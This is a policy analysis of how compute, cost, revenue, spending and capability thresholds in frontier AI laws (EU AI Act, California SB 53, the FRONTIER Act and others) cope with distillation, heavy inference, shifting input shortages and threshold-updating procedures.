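The operations involved fall into three groups, and a law may count any combination of them. Take a student with 50 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 500 billion parameters that developers trained on 30 trillion:

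- training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP
- running the teacher over the student's data: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP
- training the teacher: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The student's training compute alone is far below both the EU and American thresholds. If the Commission treated the teacher's outputs as private synthetic data, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25, and the EU would presume that the student posed a systemic risk. Adding the teacher's training compute would bring the total to just over 10^26, the American threshold. But counting all of the teacher's training compute toward every student would be excessive, since one teacher can train dozens of students, including very weak ones.

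The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate clause for distilled models, but the state deleted it. In the United States, compute and cost thresholds now cover a capable distilled model only if its own training is large enough to cross them. A company-wide duty can cover models that a leading laboratory distills from its own, but it does not cover a small outside company that collects outputs from the laboratory's models and trains on them.

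Distillation has weaknesses that make it less dangerous than benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Very small models may also lack the capacity for general, independent work, however good the teacher model is. Distilled models also come later, because the teacher has to exist first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier, although distillation is only one way they catch up.

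Developers can also combine all these methods. AlphaGo Zero used search to play better than its network could alone, trained the network to imitate that better play, and repeated the process. Ord thinks a similar cycle might greatly improve language models, but notes that no laboratory was known to have made it work as of 2025. If one did, its internal models could become much more capable before outsiders learned of it. This is a reason to require reports on internal models, whichever metric the law uses for its threshold.

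### What each metric measures

| Metric | More reinforcement learning | More inference | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Counts it, usually at the same weight as pretraining | No change | Counts the student's training, but usually not the teacher's |
| Training cost | Counts it, at a higher price per operation | No change | Exempts cheap students unless they have a separate, lower threshold |
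| Company revenue | No direct change | May rise if customers pay for longer runs | Depends on who makes the student |
| AI spending, as in the FRONTIER Act | Counts it | Leaves out serving customers | Counts the developer's own spending |
| Tested capability | Reflects the result | Depends on the budget in the test | Reflects the student's ability, if someone tests it |

Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because generating attempts is mostly inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that a chip achieves 15% to 35% of its peak speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A dollar threshold therefore gives reinforcement learning about twice the weight that a FLOP threshold does. Coincidentally, this may bring the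 total a little closer to capability.

### Proposals to count inference

In *Beyond Training*, a feasibility study of rules for inference, Ansari (2026) found that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice all base their thresholds on training and attach no duties to inference compute. Legislators could instead set a budget per task, measure a developer's total inference capacity, or place duties on companies that offer models to users.

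A budget per task is most useful as a condition of a capability test. Ord suggests testing models as if users had a large inference budget. The EU AI Act would allow this, but SB 53 would not. He also considers adding a second compute threshold of about 10^24 operations for models whose training lets them use a lot of inference. That would have singled out a few models in 2024, but reasoning training is now so common that the lower figure would probably become the main threshold for most capable language models.

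A per-task budget would be hard to apply as a direct trigger. A long job for an AI agent may consist of thousands of separate requests, and a customer can divide it in many ways. A fixed number of tokens would also correspond to a different level of capability each year. For example, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach a certain FrontierMath score, and eight months later GPT-5.2 reached the same score with less than an eighth as many.

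Total inference capacity is easier to define. It indicates how many copies of a model a developer could run at once, which matters for risks that grow with scale, such as a company using huge numbers of agents to speed up its own AI research. For example, a cluster at Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running Birch's model at 10% of its peak, could produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second.

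Capacity is a very weak indicator of the danger of any one task, however. A company that answers simple shopping questions for hundreds of millions of people needs far more of it than a small group attempting a cyberattack. The law would also have to distinguish developers from the cloud companies that rent them chips, since Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories do not use a great deal of the world's AI compute. Peak speed is not a stable measure either. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

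Duties on deployment would apply to the service instead of the model. A provider might have to verify customers who want very large amounts of inference compute, limit how fast an account can use the model, or watch for suspicious patterns of use. These duties suit the risks from inference because a provider can treat an ordinary user differently from one who runs a model for days on a hacking task.

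They still need a way to determine which providers they cover. If only models trained with more than 10^26 operations qualified, Birch's model would again be excluded. Ansari accepts training compute as a first filter but argues that it cannot govern what happens after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, recommends that governments also monitor inference compute, data and algorithmic progress.

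### Measuring use without reading prompts

Providers already record much of the relevant information because they bill by the token. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. All of them record the input and output tokens for each request, and they can separately report the tokens a model uses for reasoning. This would let a regulator see how much computation customers use without seeing what they asked.

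| Information or method | Readiness, according to Ansari | Must a regulator read prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Commercially available | No |
| Reasoning tokens and reuse of stored computation | Commercially available | No |
| Account identity and region | Commercially available | No, but identity is personal data |
| Type of work, inferred from which parts of a model are active | Two to three years | No, but it may reveal what users are doing |
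| Energy per request | Speculative | No |
| Mathematical proof that a stated model gave an answer | Five to ten years | No |

Fifteen of the 20 methods in Ansari's study have a basis in commercial products, but the study counts a method as available if the technology is in use, even if a provider could cheat. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

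A regulator could start with totals that identify nobody, such as how many accounts ran tasks above 10 million tokens and what share of all inference they used. Providers might report these totals every quarter and keep the individual records for a fixed period, to be opened only under a court order. Customers' bills would provide a partial check, since a provider that underreported tokens would have billed for more than it reported.

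Records of token use don't show intent. A mathematician and a criminal may both use 50 million tokens in a weekend, and telling them apart requires knowing what they asked or who they are. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider does not retain content. Metering is therefore poor at identifying misuse, but good for discovering how much performance depends on heavy inference and for choosing realistic test budgets.

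It also works only when a provider runs the model. Someone who runs Birch's published weights on their own chips sends no usage records to anyone. Ansari finds that no method is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and that users can fine-tune a model to remove its built-in controls.

### Heavy inference still needs hardware

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that having more chips is still an advantage when capability comes from inference. A model with a large training run can also benefit from extra inference, so Ord still expects the most capable systems to use a lot of compute. If a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A small developer might match a leading laboratory on a few tasks, but not for millions of users.

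Serving a model to many users takes far more computation than running a small set of tasks. If a million people each gave Birch's model ten tasks a day at the larger budget, serving them at 10% utilisation would take about 470,000 H100 chips, which would be hard to hide. The 1,000 tasks in the earlier example would take 100 such chips about 11 hours.

The need for compute restricts who can cause harm through scale, such as by running a vast number of agents, much more than it restricts who can carry out one serious attack. Inference also does not need a single large data centre, and Ord expects it to be easier than training to spread across locations. This would make monitoring of large clusters, customer checks and export controls less effective.

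The hardware limit weakens as prices fall. In Epoch AI's example, a task costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. At the fastest rate of decline Epoch AI considers plausible, it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A high inference cost may give governments a year or two in which only rich users can afford a dangerous capability, but governments cannot tell from a training threshold when that period has begun.

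## What happens to each metric when the scarce input changes?

Training a model takes chips, electricity, data, money and skilled researchers, and a shortage of any one can hold a developer back. An input is binding when more of it would make models more capable but more of the others would help little.

Suppose a developer has 18 trillion tokens of good text. A common rule for balancing model size and data is 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 900 billion parameters and a training run of about 10^26 operations. With ten times as many chips but no more text, the developer could train a bigger model or repeat the same text, but the extra computation would improve the model less than before because data would now be the scarce input. If the developer instead had ten times as much text and the same chips, computation would be scarce.

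A threshold on training compute works best when compute is the scarce input. The developer with the most compute then tends to have the best model, so ranking models by training operations roughly ranks them by capability. If data or research skill is the scarce input, two models trained with the same number of operations can differ widely in capability.

### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade under four physical limits.

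| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 | Multiple of the American threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 100 to 3,000 |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | 200 to 20,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 1,000 to 50,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 600 to 2 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP | 30,000 to 1 million |

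Latency is the unavoidable delay while chips compute each step and exchange results. Many training steps have to happen in sequence, so beyond some point extra chips can't make a run finish sooner. The estimate for data is the least certain, partly because nobody knows how much images, video and synthetic text will help.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, with power as the tightest limit and chips the next. It considered four limits, which did not include research skill, and left open whether investors would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that the cluster would cost.

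Even the lowest figure in the table is 100 times the American threshold, so a rich company could still train a model that the law covers despite these shortages. The shortages would affect how far beyond the threshold the leading companies can go and how much everyone else pays to reach it.

### What is scarce in 2026

Chips were the scarce input for most of 2026, although the component in short supply has changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that in late 2024 the shortage was in advanced packaging, which joins a chip's processor to its memory, and that in 2025 it moved to memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both components in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production.

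Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, forecast that AI's share of the output of TSMC's newest widely used manufacturing process would rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. They wrote in March that the big cloud companies would spend more if they could get the chips, so money was not yet the limit. In November, Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, still saw little prospect of relief from high prices.

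*Кремния достаточно, мегаватт не хватает. ИИ создаёт необычный кризис поставок* (Antipov, 2026) describes a shortage of power rather than chips, which could leave expensive equipment sitting in warehouses. Both shortages can exist at once, since one company may lack a grid connection for its chips while another has power but no chips.

Much of the pressure comes from running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Anthropic has made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at busy times, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

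This matters for thresholds because a company can be short of chips overall without that shortage limiting its next training run. A six-month run on all of the Colossus 2 data centre, at 40% utilisation, would perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, about 18 times as many as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the data centre's owner has instead agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic, along with all of Colossus 1, for up to $15 billion a year. The hardware for much larger runs exists, but companies have more profitable uses for it.

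### If chips or power bind

A shortage of chips or power slows the growth of the largest training runs, so fewer new models cross a compute threshold each year. But it would do little to stop a determined company from reaching 10^26 operations. The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and at the same power it could reach 10^26 operations in about six months.

Shortages affect a dollar threshold more quickly. The rental price of an Nvidia H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Buyers who could not get newer chips had turned to the H100, a 2022 chip that would normally be losing value. At 40% utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would have cost $94 million at the August price and $115 million at the September price. A law covering every model that cost over $100 million would have exempted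 this run in August and covered the same run in September.

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have avoided this result because they also required 10^26 operations. Under those bills, rising prices could only have brought back large models whose training cost had fallen below the dollar threshold. Under a test of company spending, a developer that rents its chips appears to do more AI work whenever the rental price rises. Revenue could rise or fall, because developers can charge more for scarce tokens but have fewer to sell. Chiam and colleagues believe Anthropic would have grown even faster in February with more computing power.

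### If data binds

When good data is the scarce input, developers pay people to produce it. The work has moved from labelling pictures to writing difficult tasks, building simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and writing rules for grading their attempts. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In China, 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of someone using a piece of software.

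Mercor, which supplies such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds training environments. The laboratories together spend over $10 billion a year on training data, according to a rough industry estimate in *Feeding the machine*.

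That is still far less than they spend on computing, which at Anthropic alone came to nearly $10 billion in one quarter. This suggests that data is not the main constraint, but it could still be if more money doesn't quickly buy more good data. 虎嗅 reports that developers have begun testing whether purchased data improves their models and have blacklisted suppliers of messy data.

This spending adds little to an operation count. Suppose a developer pays lawyers $100 million, at $400 an hour, to create 250,000 tasks, one per hour. A model with 100 billion active parameters attempts each task 64 times, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and is trained on all the attempts. This takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.13% of the American threshold. The cost tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would also have excluded the lawyers' pay. The FRONTIER Act would presumably count it as AI spending,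 and it would be a tenth of the $1 billion needed for the middle tier.

When human data is scarce, developers can also train on synthetic data, which takes compute to generate. Epoch AI thought this might allow training to keep growing indefinitely, though it would require a lot of computation. EU law would count much of that computation, but California's law might not.

Capability tests do reflect better data, but developers can also use the data market to inflate their scores. 虎嗅 describes reports of developers buying test questions to improve their rankings. Even if a regulator keeps its questions secret, a developer could commission thousands of similar ones.

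### If capital binds

AI companies have relied on investors and cloud companies to keep spending more. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and to take up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, this spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

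In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, which gave investors more reason to worry. It is too early to tell whether this ends the chip shortage or only interrupts it. Memory makers have often overbuilt after shortages, and Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that they could do so again.

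If funding did dry up, very large runs would become rarer, and more of the progress would have to come from small, efficient runs that a compute threshold misses. Cheaper chips would also weaken the dollar threshold. At September's price of $3.28 an hour, $100 million buys about 4.3 × 10^25 operations on H100s, but at $2 an hour it would buy about 7 × 10^25. Companies that still had money could then train larger models without reaching the dollar threshold.

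The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would delay the effect on its spending test. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion a year for three years and then cut spending to $200 million a year would remain in the middle tier for another two and a half years, provided its revenue stayed high enough. This delay seems desirable because the laboratory would still have the models it had trained. Revenue might become a better guide to which companies can train frontier models, since developers would have to pay for training from sales, and Alder, the hypothetical laboratory with no product, would probably close or find a buyer.

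### If research skill binds, or AI supplies it

Where good researchers are the scarce input, the best teams get more capability from the same training compute than their rivals do. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even within one company, so models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability.

Skill also spreads in ways that chips do not. Researchers change employers or found their own companies, and DeepSeek reproduced the main advance of OpenAI's o1 within a few months. Caputo opposes restricting the ideas themselves, the way American law restricts nuclear secrets, except perhaps in a few very dangerous areas. He argues that regulators would not know which ideas to restrict and would stifle useful research.

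AI that can do the research would disrupt thresholds more. Suppose a developer trains two models six months apart, each with 8 × 10^25 operations and at the same cost. In between, its AI systems find methods that are five times as efficient. The second model has the effective compute of a 4 × 10^26 run using the earlier methods, but its operation count and training cost are the same as the first's, and both models are below the American threshold.

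Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists substantial automation of research among the most credible reasons AI development could depart from current trends. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis. METR's review of Anthropic is the best sign that this automation has begun, but it covers one company over a fairly short period. Nobody has yet observed how well a legal threshold works when research is mostly automated.

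Automated research might need a great deal of computing power. Caputo suggests that companies could learn to turn compute into new methods at a fairly predictable rate. Compute would then be the scarce input again, but the relevant quantity would be what a company uses for all its experiments, and the EU and California largely exclude experiments when they count a model's compute. Epoch AI estimates that experiments already account for about a third of the power that AI uses, with training and inference each taking about another third.

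### Scarce inputs against metrics

Table cells marked E rest mainly on evidence, such as market prices, statutory text or published measurements, and those marked R rest mainly on reasoning. "Training cost" means the price of computation alone, as in SB 1047, and "AI spending" follows the FRONTIER Act's definition.

| What binds | Training compute | Training cost | Company revenue | AI spending | Tested capability |
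|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or power | Fewer new models cross (R) | Identical runs cost more, so more cross (E) | Higher prices but fewer sales (R) | Rises for the same work if chips are rented (E) | Still measures the result (R) |
| Data | Misses experts' pay (E) | Misses experts' pay (E) | No direct change (R) | Probably counts it (R) | Reflects better data, but developers may buy similar questions (E) |
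| Capital | Fewer large runs, and misses efficient small ones (R) | Chip rents fall, so fewer runs cross (E for rents, R for coverage) | Better guide to who can afford training (R) | Companies drop out after a delay (R) | Catches efficient small models if someone tests them (R) |
| Human research skill | Underrates the best teams' models (E) | Same, and leaves out salaries (E) | No direct change (R) | Probably counts salaries (R) | Reflects better methods (R) |
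| Nothing, because AI automates research | Capability jumps while the count stays the same (R) | Capability jumps while the cost stays the same (R) | Rises late, if at all (R) | Counts computing for research, but not how well it works (R) | Catches the jump if tests are frequent (R) |

### Did the law depend on pretraining?

Early in 2025, Caputo argued that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. While that was true, regulation was fairly easy. Large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of power, which governments could track. Scaling research made it possible to roughly predict what a run would produce, and only a few rich companies could afford one.

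He thought this period might be ending because developers were running short of good text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models were already trained on around 15 trillion. He used the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest capability that pretraining alone could reach under such limits.

If that frontier turned out to be a firm limit, Caputo expected more companies to reach it. The leaders would buy fewer chips for pretraining, chips would become cheaper, and other companies would catch up. Regulators would then have to watch many developers pursuing different methods, and export controls on chips would become much less effective. Alternatively, he wrote, companies might find new ways to turn compute into capability, and the leaders would keep their advantage.

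His diagnosis of the law has held up well. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning and inference, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The evidence for a ceiling on pretraining is weaker. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, so pretraining was evidently not exhausted, even if the improvement came from better methods rather than larger runs.

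The crowding has mostly not happened either. Chip prices rose for most of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI found in June that the four-month gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier had widened slightly since October 2025. That is still a short lead, so Caputo was right to expect many capable followers. But the second possibility, a return to scale in other forms, describes the leading companies better.

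Lawmakers have partly adapted. Caputo doubted that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" could cover reasoning models unless it was stretched a long way. The Commission's guidelines did stretch it later that year, and SB 53 also counts training after the initial run. Both still count operations one model at a time, so his criticism still applies to the capability that developers get from experts, experiments and inference.

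## Can thresholds be updated or combined so that they keep their meaning?

The drafters of frontier AI laws expected their thresholds to become outdated, and most of the laws include a procedure for changing them. Some of these procedures are much faster than others, and one can move a threshold in only one direction.

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the metric became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years. A regulator may therefore need the power to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

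### The European Commission's unused power

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the figure of 10^25 FLOP and add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capability. It does so by delegated act, which changes part of a law without a new vote on the whole. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

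By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently neither changed the threshold nor published a proposal to do so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a Commission page with the text as of July 27, 2026, still gives 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 package of amendments to the Act, did not amend Article 51.

The Commission has been considering a change to the compute threshold since at least July 2025, when MLex reporter Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that it would brief member states on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Erben and colleagues also proposed that year that regulators and expert groups conduct regular reviews. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note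 from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The case for raising it has weakened since then. A threshold of 10^26, the American figure, would exempt many unremarkable models from the presumption of systemic risk. But it would also exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, some of which advanced the frontier. Those models would still be classified as having systemic risk if they had high-impact capabilities, because capability is sufficient under Article 51. The Commission would then have to prove the capability or designate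 the models one by one, and for that it would probably need the criteria it has put off developing.

### Yearly advice in California

California's SB 53 does not let any agency change its definitions. The California Department of Technology must instead recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It reports to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law. The department has to take five things into account:

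- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

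The last three favour counting compute or revenue over testing models. None of the five directly concerns how dangerous a model is, though the department must also consider new technology and research. The statute also directs the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the department took this literally, it would recommend a higher threshold as training runs grew, even if smaller models had become dangerous.

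The first recommendations are due after only a year of experience with SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, describes a dilemma that applies to every such review. Lawmakers who respond too early may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The reports and incident notices required by SB 53 should provide better evidence for later reviews, but mostly about developers that the current definitions cover.

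### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security more power than California's department has. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary could use regulations to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. The bill includes no power to lower a threshold.

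This restriction fits badly with the criteria in the next paragraph of the bill. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level most likely to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The factors to consider include algorithmic efficiency, hardware efficiency, development costs and inflation. Cheaper hardware and inflation are reasons to raise a threshold, because they push smaller companies above it. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower one, because they reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

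Suppose a model capable of causing a catastrophe takes at least 10^26 operations to train today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an equally capable model will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in two years. The criteria would then justify a threshold near 10^25, but the Under Secretary could only keep the present one or raise it. States probably could not regulate such a model themselves, since the Act would override their rules on the same subjects.

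A mistaken increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 and a model trained at 2 × 10^26 then turned out to be dangerous, going back to 10^26 would mean lowering the threshold. A court might accept that the power to make a regulation includes the power to repeal it, but the bill does not settle whether it does here.

A reasonable defence of the restriction is that it assures small developers that an agency cannot extend the law to them without a vote of Congress. This defence works well for revenue and spending, which tend to rise across the whole industry, but less well for compute, where the reason for lowering the threshold would be that smaller training runs had become more dangerous.

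Even an increase could take a long time. The Under Secretary would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations*. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new figure would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the need for a change arose just after one review, and the next came two years later and led to a year of rulemaking, the old threshold would stay in force for three and a half years, including the 180-day delay. With efficiency tripling every year, the effective compute of a model at the threshold would grow 47-fold in that time.

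Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or limiting the comment period, and agencies can skip some steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of advanced chips to China.

The FRONTIER Act handles outdated tests better than outdated thresholds. An organisation that wants a licence to assess the largest developers must explain how its benchmarks and methods will keep pace with technology, and it loses the licence if they become obsolete. But this protection applies only to developers in the top tier, so it does not cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

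### A vote of Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 operations to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Like an ordinary law, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature.

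Legislators have more reason to keep control of the definition here than in a law about transparency. A covered developer that released a model without taking part in the programme would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, so the definition determines which models need the government's involvement before release. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force at least one debate about the definition. That is a poor substitute for regular updates, because threefold annual gains over seven years would multiply the effective compute of a 10^26 run by about 2,200.

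| Law or bill | Who decides | What can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute figure, up or down, and capability benchmarks | The change must be necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | Any of the three definitions | Needs a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The figures for compute, revenue and AI spending | Increases only |
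| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, after a proposal from the Energy Secretary | The whole definition | Needs a joint resolution |

### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A law can avoid these procedures by tying its threshold to something that changes with the technology. For example, it might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

Such a threshold would keep the regulator's workload small. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 11 notable models a year would fall within that range by 2030, with 3 in its conservative scenario and 56 in its aggressive one. It projected a total of 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 by then, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first figures are annual and the second are cumulative. Still,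 raising a fixed threshold once would reduce the workload much less. Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 by 2030.

This threshold would be hard to apply because developers keep their largest runs secret. The largest known run in September 2026 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If David Sacks is right about the leading models, the largest runs take about 10^27, and the threshold would be 10^26. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^25 operations could not tell whether the law would apply. The answer could even change during training if a competitor finished a bigger run.

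A regulator could solve much of this by collecting confidential compute figures, publishing a threshold once a year and applying the threshold in force when training began. The threshold would be slightly out of date, but developers would know which one applied. The regulator would also need a rule for years in which the largest training run did not grow, as seems to have happened between 2025 and early 2026.

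Efficient models at the frontier are harder to cover. If the largest training run takes 10^27 operations, a threshold set at a tenth of that would be 10^26, and most of this year's Claude models would again fall outside the law. A threshold relative to the largest run identifies the developers who use the most compute, who no longer always have the most capable models.

Comparing performance instead would avoid that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier systems as those "whose performance is no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It recommends a basic level of audit for all of these and more demanding requirements for the companies closest to the best performance. A one-year window would cover the efficient Claude models and the best open-weight models, which were about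 four months behind in June.

A threshold set relative to state-of-the-art performance would be harder to apply as a legal trigger. A developer cannot measure a model's performance before training it, and the comparison with other models depends on which benchmarks the regulator uses. The regulator would also have to decide whether the "state of the art" includes models that a company uses only internally. Including them would prevent other companies from seeing where the threshold is, while excluding them would let a leading laboratory keep the threshold lower by delaying a release.

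### Dangers that drop out

A relative threshold of either kind eventually stops covering models that are as dangerous as ever. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in November 2026. If models keep improving, a new model with the same ability in 2028 would probably be more than a year behind the best, and the law would not cover it. Hospitals and utilities might have better defences by then, but a threshold based on the age of an ability would exempt the model whether or not they did.

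*Legal Considerations* describes an alternative based on what the regulator knows. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company needs a licence to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning one that is missing from a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A frontier AI law could similarly cover models with unfamiliar abilities and stop covering them once regulators understood the risks. That understanding is a better reason to stop covering a model than its age. But a familiar danger may still need controls, and someone would have to decide when a type of model had become familiar enough.

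The capability test in SB 1047's May 2024 version worked the opposite way. Its standard stayed fixed at the capability of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so the compute needed to qualify would have fallen as algorithms improved.

The two approaches diverge quickly. Suppose the largest run in a given year uses 10^27 operations, so that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run is 10^26, and a legislature wants to keep covering the capability that a 10^26 run achieves that year. If the largest run grows fivefold and efficiency triples each year, after two years the relative threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^27, while the compute needed for the original capability falls to 1.1 × 10^25. The first number is 225 times the second, so no single adjustment of a compute threshold could both follow the frontier and keep covering the original capability.

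### "And" tests and "or" tests

A legislature can combine two conditions instead of looking for a perfect one. Coverage narrows if a model or developer must meet both conditions and widens if meeting either one is enough.

Suppose that there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A compute threshold covers 8 of the dangerous models and 30 of the harmless ones, and a spending threshold covers 6 of the dangerous and 15 of the harmless. If the two conditions make their mistakes independently, they give the following results on average:

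| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 10 | Harmless models covered, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 | 30 |
| Spending alone | 6 | 15 |
| Compute and spending | About 5 | 5 |
| Compute or spending | About 9 | 40 |

The "and" test exempts almost all the harmless models but misses half of the dangerous ones. The "or" test misses only about one dangerous model but unnecessarily burdens 40 developers, if each model has a different developer. In practice, the two conditions tend to misclassify the same models, because companies that spend a lot also tend to use a lot of compute. The two combined rules therefore differ less than they do in the table. A second condition adds most when it measures something different from the first.

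The choice also determines what happens when one condition becomes outdated. In an "and" test, a condition that few companies still meet excludes models even if the other condition still works, as the training-cost floor in SB 1047 eventually would have. In an "or" test, a condition that has become too easy to meet covers a growing number of harmless models, but an overly strict one does little damage because the other still applies. An "or" test is safer when the duties are light and legislators worry most about missing a dangerous model. An "and" test suits heavy duties, because wrongly covering a harmless model is then expensive for its developer.

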